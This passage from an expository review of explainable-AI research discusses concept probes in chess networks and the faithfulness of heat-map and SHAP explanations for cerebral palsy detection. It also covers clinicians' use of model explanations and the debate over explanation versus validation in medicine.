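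A failure in another puzzle supports this. The networks missed the winning bishop move, and the map gave that bishop very low importance. Nothing else on the board revealed where the bishop was, so the map explains the mistake. Hammersborg and Strümke judged that the maps picked out most of the immediate threats in positions from famous games. They have not tested the maps on other people and say that such tests are needed. A map also covers the probabilities of all moves at once, so a square that matters for one candidate move can be obscured by squares that matter for another.

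### Changing the input to suit a probe

A probe's score does not reveal what information the probe relies on. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, try to make that visible by running the process in reverse. They keep the network and the probe fixed and look for a small change to the input that makes the probe report the concept. The search minimises

λ₁ × (distance between the probe's output and the desired output) + λ₂ × (size of the change)

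and uses gradients, which indicate how the probe's output responds to each part of the input.

The clearest result comes from a small network trained on Californian house prices, where the concept was the number of bedrooms per occupant. When Hammersborg and Strümke raised the probe's output for five groups of houses, the bedrooms and occupants changed as expected. But the average number of rooms also rose in three cases, and so did the median income in one, though neither is part of the ratio. Houses with more bedrooms tend to have more rooms, and the network's representation had mixed the two. A good probe score alone would have suggested that the network represented the ratio separately.

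Changing an image's pixels directly produced faint noise that satisfied the probe but that a human couldn't interpret, so Hammersborg and Strümke changed a compressed version of each image and converted the result back. For handwritten digits, they probed for closed loops, as in 0, 6, 8 and 9. Every digit they tried satisfied the probe after the changes, but many looked very different from the original.

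In 6×6 chess, the search could add or remove pieces to create a threat to a queen, and a separate network penalised illegal positions. Most attempts succeeded, but many of the new positions also contained changes unrelated to the queen. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute these changes to the search, which cannot alter a position gradually because it has to work with whole pieces. The changes might also reflect what the network has learned, and the pictures do not show which explanation is right. The results also depend heavily on the balance between λ₁ and λ₂. In the image tests, different settings turned the same item of clothing into very different pictures.

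### Readable information and the choice of move

Concept backpropagation uses only the layers between the input and the probe, so it cannot show whether the network uses the concept to choose a move. Concept detection has the same limitation, as Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledged in their first chess paper. Humans count pieces to judge who is winning. Both of their small-board networks represented the difference in pieces, but the scores do not guarantee that the networks connected it with winning.

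One way to test whether a model uses a concept is to measure the concept's effect on the output. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) takes the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept and calculates how much the model's output would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. If the output wouldn't change, the concept may be detectable in the activations but irrelevant to the output.

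Changing a concept is harder. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so an experimenter cannot remove one concept without introducing another. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept.

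In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) did edit the activations of a newer Leela network with 15 layers. They connected each layer to the network's move-choosing output to see which move would rank first if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Many of the winning moves were sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the final choice was a quiet move.

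The network had looked ahead to some extent even in the puzzles it failed. Probes could identify the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in puzzles the network solved. Interfering with the squares involved in that line also made the winning move less likely, so the information affected the output but was outweighed. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

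This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, though its role may be smaller than the size of the recovery suggests. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 34% of those that no layer had solved before. Bolder play helps with sacrifice puzzles in general, so some of the recovered solutions may have little to do with removing an override. The causal tests also cover only one network, whose architecture differs from that of the one Hammersborg and Strümke probed.

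Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested whether probes keep working in unfamiliar positions. They used ordinary chess positions to fit probes to a network that plays at grandmaster level without search, then tried the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Accuracy fell for all six concepts and all three kinds of probe. For knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), the accuracy of one kind of probe fell from 84% to 72%. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the drops in the detailed results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6.

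Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. The drop could also be partly due to the probes and the positions used to fit them, if the probes had learned features that accompany a concept in ordinary chess but are missing in Chess960. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) likewise notes that different probe data sets can give inconsistent results. Accuracy also fell in the deeper layers, from 70–85% to 50–65%, which Lomasov and colleagues describe as a drift towards "alien" representations. As with AlphaZero's fading concepts, a more modest explanation is that the network may have already used the information or stored it in a form the probes could not read.

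## Checking explanations in medicine, and what they add to trust

An explanation can misdescribe the model, or describe it correctly and still be useless to the person reading it. The Shapley axioms do not prevent the first failure, and the II-map prevents it only partly, for the network trained behind the mask. Strümke and her co-authors have tested medical explanations for both failures, mostly in work on the early detection of cerebral palsy.

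Cerebral palsy is a movement disorder that affects about two in every 1,000 children. Specially trained clinicians can recognise signs of it in how a baby moves three to five months after term, but few have this skill. Daniel Groos and colleagues developed a model using videos of 557 infants at high risk. Software reduces each video to a moving skeleton of body points, such as wrists, hips and ankles. Seventy neural networks then estimate the risk in each five-second window, and the model takes the median. In 139 test videos, it identified 15 of the 21 infants who had cerebral palsy and correctly ruled out the condition in 111 of the 118 who did not.

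### Altering the body points that matter

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses. Researchers often measure it with a perturbation test. They rank the body points by the explanation's scores, alter the k highest-ranked points, and record the average size of the change in the prediction, |f(X) − f(X′)|, where X is the original input and X′ the altered one. They then restore those points and alter all the others. If the ranking is faithful, altering the top points should change the prediction a lot and altering the rest should change it little. A random ranking serves as the baseline.

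Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, first tried this on a network that recognises everyday actions. They compared GradCAM with its predecessor CAM, which weights the activations by the network's output weights instead of by gradients. They moved body points by distances from 2.5 centimetres, which is within the camera's tracking error, to 80 centimetres. For "writing", which the network often misclassified, moving randomly chosen points changed the prediction more than moving the top-ranked ones at every distance except the largest. For "jump up", which the network almost always got right, CAM, GradCAM and random selection did equally well up to 5 centimetres, and beyond that random selection seemed to do better. CAM and GradCAM mostly did better than random selection for two other actions.

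Pellano and colleagues concluded that the test was unreliable for this network, because even large displacements hardly changed its output. That is plausible, but a random ranking could also do better because the explanations were wrong. CAM and GradCAM ranked the points identically, but their agreement is not independent evidence, because the two formulas differ only by a constant factor in a network that averages its last activations and feeds them straight to the output.

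The researchers had more confidence in stability, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. CAM and GradCAM were far more stable than random scores. But this test is easy to pass, since a method that marked the same joints in every video would be perfectly stable.

The results for cerebral palsy were better. Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*, moved body points by 1% of the infant's height in 160 five-second video windows. Altering the top-ranked points gave a score of 0.78 for CAM and 0.79 for GradCAM, and altering the other points gave 0.53 and 0.49. A random ranking scored 0.70 in both tests. These scores accumulate the change in predicted risk as k goes from 1 to 19, so the average change was only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the model's ten network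 designs, the random ranking found the important points better than either method. The windows came only from videos that the model classified correctly, so the test doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful when the model is wrong, which is when a clinician would most need them.

### Altering the network instead

Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, questioned the displacement method used in the action study, although Strümke is a co-author of both papers. They left the skeleton alone and altered the network. It has a learned weight for each body point, and they set the weights of chosen points close to zero. (The masking is only partial, because neighbouring points still receive the masked point's data.)

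Before masking, their cerebral palsy network had a sensitivity of 94.4%, the share of positive cases it recognised. Masking the ten points SHAP ranked as the strongest evidence for cerebral palsy cut this to 37.2%, while masking ten random points cut it only to 61.2%. This is good evidence that SHAP found points the network relies on. But masking the ten points SHAP ranked as evidence *against* cerebral palsy also reduced sensitivity, to 63.5%. Removing evidence against a diagnosis should make the network give that diagnosis more often, so some of the loss probably comes from general damage to the network.

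The second experiment used three everyday actions. Masking points completely ruined the network's accuracy, so Tempel and colleagues changed the weights by 35% instead:

| Accuracy (%) | Picking something up | Reading | Putting on a shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 97.1 | 79.7 | 84.5 |
| 5 highest-ranked points altered | 56.0 | 37.1 | 40.0 |
| 5 lowest-ranked points altered | 80.7 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
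| 5 random points altered | 74.4 | 48.3 | 56.8 |
| 10 highest-ranked points altered | 54.4 | 8.6 | 41.6 |
| 10 lowest-ranked points altered | 73.4 | 31.4 | 50.2 |
| 10 random points altered | 29.4 | 8.9 | 28.3 |

When five points were changed, the results were what one would expect from a faithful ranking. When ten were changed, random changes did more harm than SHAP-guided ones for two of the three actions, although changing random points should do less harm than changing the highest-ranked points and more than changing the lowest-ranked. The harm may depend on which points change together, which a ranking of single points cannot capture.

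The size of the alteration matters too. When the researchers altered the ten highest-ranked points for "reading" by only 15%, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 87.6%. The faithfulness score ignores whether accuracy rises or falls, so this improvement counted in SHAP's favour.

### When the altered data look unreal

Each of these tests has a weakness. Setting a body point's coordinates to zero moves it to the centre of the skeleton and produces a body that no child has, much as removing a piece from a chessboard can produce an unrealistic position. Such bodies were not in the training data, so a change in the network's output may be due to the strange input and reveal little about the missing point's importance. Small displacements keep the skeleton realistic but may hardly affect the prediction. Altering the weights keeps the input realistic but changes the network that SHAP explained. A small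 effect also may not mean that a point is unimportant, because the two legs may provide the same information, as height in centimetres and in inches does.

Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, tried to make the changes more lifelike by speeding up or slowing down whole body segments, guided by the range of speeds in other infants, while keeping bone lengths the same. They did this in 493 windows with a very high predicted risk and 493 with a very low one.

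In the high-risk windows, CAM gave most weight to the head, and GradCAM to the head, neck and shoulders. Changing the speed of those parts barely changed the median risk of 0.89. Speeding up the rest of the body lowered it to between 0.36 and 0.15 with CAM's grouping, and to below 0.20 with GradCAM's. In the low-risk windows, slowing the arms and right leg, which CAM ranked highest, raised the risk from 0.02 to 0.20, while slowing the other parts raised it only to about 0.05. Slowing the right leg and hip, which GradCAM ranked highest, raised it to 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the other joints. If the rankings were faithful, changing the highest-ranked parts would have had the larger effect, but this happened in only one of the four comparisons.

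Pellano and colleagues suggest that their changes may not capture how infants move their heads, or that the model mainly responds to the limbs. The comparison is also uneven, because the rest of the body has more joints than the head, and some of the faster settings went well beyond the typical range. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to read the heat maps as a guide to what raised the risk. SHAP values also differed from the heat maps, though for a different network. Tempel and colleagues examined an infant with cerebral palsy and found the largest values in the limbs and small ones in the head.

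By altering the movements, the experiment showed that faster arm and leg movements lower the model's risk estimate. The high-risk heat maps would not have suggested this. A clinical study is still needed to determine whether limb speed is a useful sign of cerebral palsy.

### What doctors made of the pictures

A faithful explanation must also be useful to someone. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2024), Hicks, Storås and colleagues, with Strümke as last author, asked medical professionals about a model that detects polyps, growths in the bowel that can develop into cancer. The analysis covers 54 participants from eight countries, with experience ranging from a few years to more than 50.

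Each participant saw ten images, each with the model's prediction and two explanations. One explanation was a GradCAM heat map, with the most important areas in red. The other used SHAP to colour patches of the image according to whether they supported or opposed the prediction. The model was right and confident in seven cases, right but unsure in one, and confidently wrong in two. Participants chose the more helpful explanation for each case and then answered general questions.

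Most participants wanted an explanation along with the prediction. When asked what would be useful in clinical practice, 30 of the 54 chose GradCAM, 3 chose SHAP, 14 wanted both, 4 would accept either and 3 wanted neither. Agreement on individual cases was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.049, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Hicks and colleagues contrast this with a second measure of 0.794, which they call fair. The two figures are compatible because the second reflects how reliable the average of all 54 opinions is. For a single participant, it is only 0.067.

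In their comments on why they liked GradCAM, participants said it was intuitive, and several said the red area was usually on the polyp. But a heat map is meant to show which parts of the image the model used, so if the model relies on the wrong part, the map should highlight that part. Someone who prefers maps that mark the polyp may therefore prefer a map that makes the model look reliable over one that accurately shows what it used. One participant did use the map critically and, because the red was in the wrong place, doubted that the program could identify polyps. Another had misread SHAP's colours as marking diseased and healthy tissue. A third said there was no time to check explanations during a colonoscopy.

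The survey measured preferences but did not test whether either explanation helped doctors accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, which would be a better measure of usefulness.

Strümke also co-authored two studies of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) adapted GradCAM to mark the parts of the curve that a network used to measure wave heights and the intervals between waves. They hoped such maps could also lead to new medical knowledge. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed doctors GradCAM maps for a network that predicts a patient's sex. Based on the doctors' feedback, the researchers concluded that the maps did not give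 doctors meaningful information and were not useful in the clinic.

These studies of movement, polyps and electrocardiograms use feature attributions and heat maps rather than the concept-based explanations that Strümke and Hammersborg developed for chess. Hicks and colleagues leave concepts to future work. One obstacle, according to Tempel and colleagues, is that defining a subtle pattern of movement across many joints would take a lot of work.

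### A graph that clinicians could check

Strümke's most recent work on the subject suggests that clinicians may want something simpler. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed the introduction of the cerebral palsy model at a hospital clinic for 18 months, and they presented the paper at a software engineering conference in April 2026. The developers had expected clinicians to need technical explanations, but the clinicians could not say what kind when asked. So the team showed them only the prediction and waited for questions.

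For the second infant, the model gave a risk of 1%, while the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what in the video the prediction was based on. The team responded with a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window. When the model gave the third infant a risk of 8%, the clinicians went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose, and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that a clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs.

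The most revealing case was the eighth infant, who had a predicted risk of 76% although the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. The specialist first thought "what did I miss?", then watched the video again and carried out a further assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to follow the child more closely.

The graph largely avoids the faithfulness problem, because each point on it is the model's own prediction for that window. It shows when the predicted risk is high but leaves the clinician to work out why. This is also a weakness, because the graph doesn't show whether the model responded to the fist. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians assume that the model reasons as they do and give its output too much weight.

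The study is small, with nine infants and three clinicians, and it does not report whether the eighth infant developed cerebral palsy. It therefore shows that clinicians were willing to use the model, but not whether they made better decisions with it. Strümke and Adde were informants as well as co-authors, though two other authors collected and analysed the data. NTNU, the hospital and Adde could benefit financially if the system is sold.

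### Trust in people

Strümke objects to the idea that explanations should make people trust a machine. In a 2024 interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Intelligence explained*, Strümke calls it "meaningless to talk about trusting or having confidence in mechanical processes" and compares it to asking whether we should have confidence in a quadratic equation. In this view, trust is for "players" (presumably a translation of the Norwegian *aktører*, or actors), and machines are "still not considered to be" players, which leaves open that this could change.

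If that is right, a patient trusts the clinician who makes the decision, the hospital that chose the system and the developers who tested it. An explanation can help those people deserve that trust. A developer can use a heat map to find out that a model relies on a mark in the corner of an image. A clinician can look in an explanation for a reason to overrule the model. The specialist in the cerebral palsy study said she wanted the graph because she would be accountable for the final decision.

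In the interview, Strümke gives further reasons for explaining models, because people cannot protect their own interests if they don't understand what is going on, and because models may have found answers that humans have not. But she says that every explanation of something complicated leaves information out, and that somebody has to decide what. On this account, whoever designs the explanation is partly responsible for what the clinician misses.

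The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not prescribe SHAP, heat maps or any other method. Discussions of explainable AI often suggest a more specific legal duty to explain than this.

### Explanation or validation

Another argument is that medicine needs explanations less than it needs evidence that a system works. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients benefit. An unfaithful explanation could even do harm by making a wrong prediction more convincing. However, a trial measures average performance, while a clinician has to decide about one patient, who may differ from those in the trial. An explanation might reveal that the model is relying on something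 irrelevant in that patient's case.

In *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), Amann, Vetter and colleagues, including Strümke, applied the arguments for and against explainability to a system that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. They found that the value of an explanation depends on whether a good one is technically possible, how well the system has been validated, who uses it, and what part it plays in the decision. Two nurses interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* made similar distinctions. One saw less need for a complex explanation when a system allocates beds than when it diagnoses pneumonia, and the other thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

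The validation of the cerebral palsy model is not yet conclusive. The test set included so few affected infants that the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity runs from about 48% to 89%. A larger trial would narrow that range. To find out whether the graph or a heat map adds anything, researchers would have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without it, then check those decisions against the children's eventual diagnoses.
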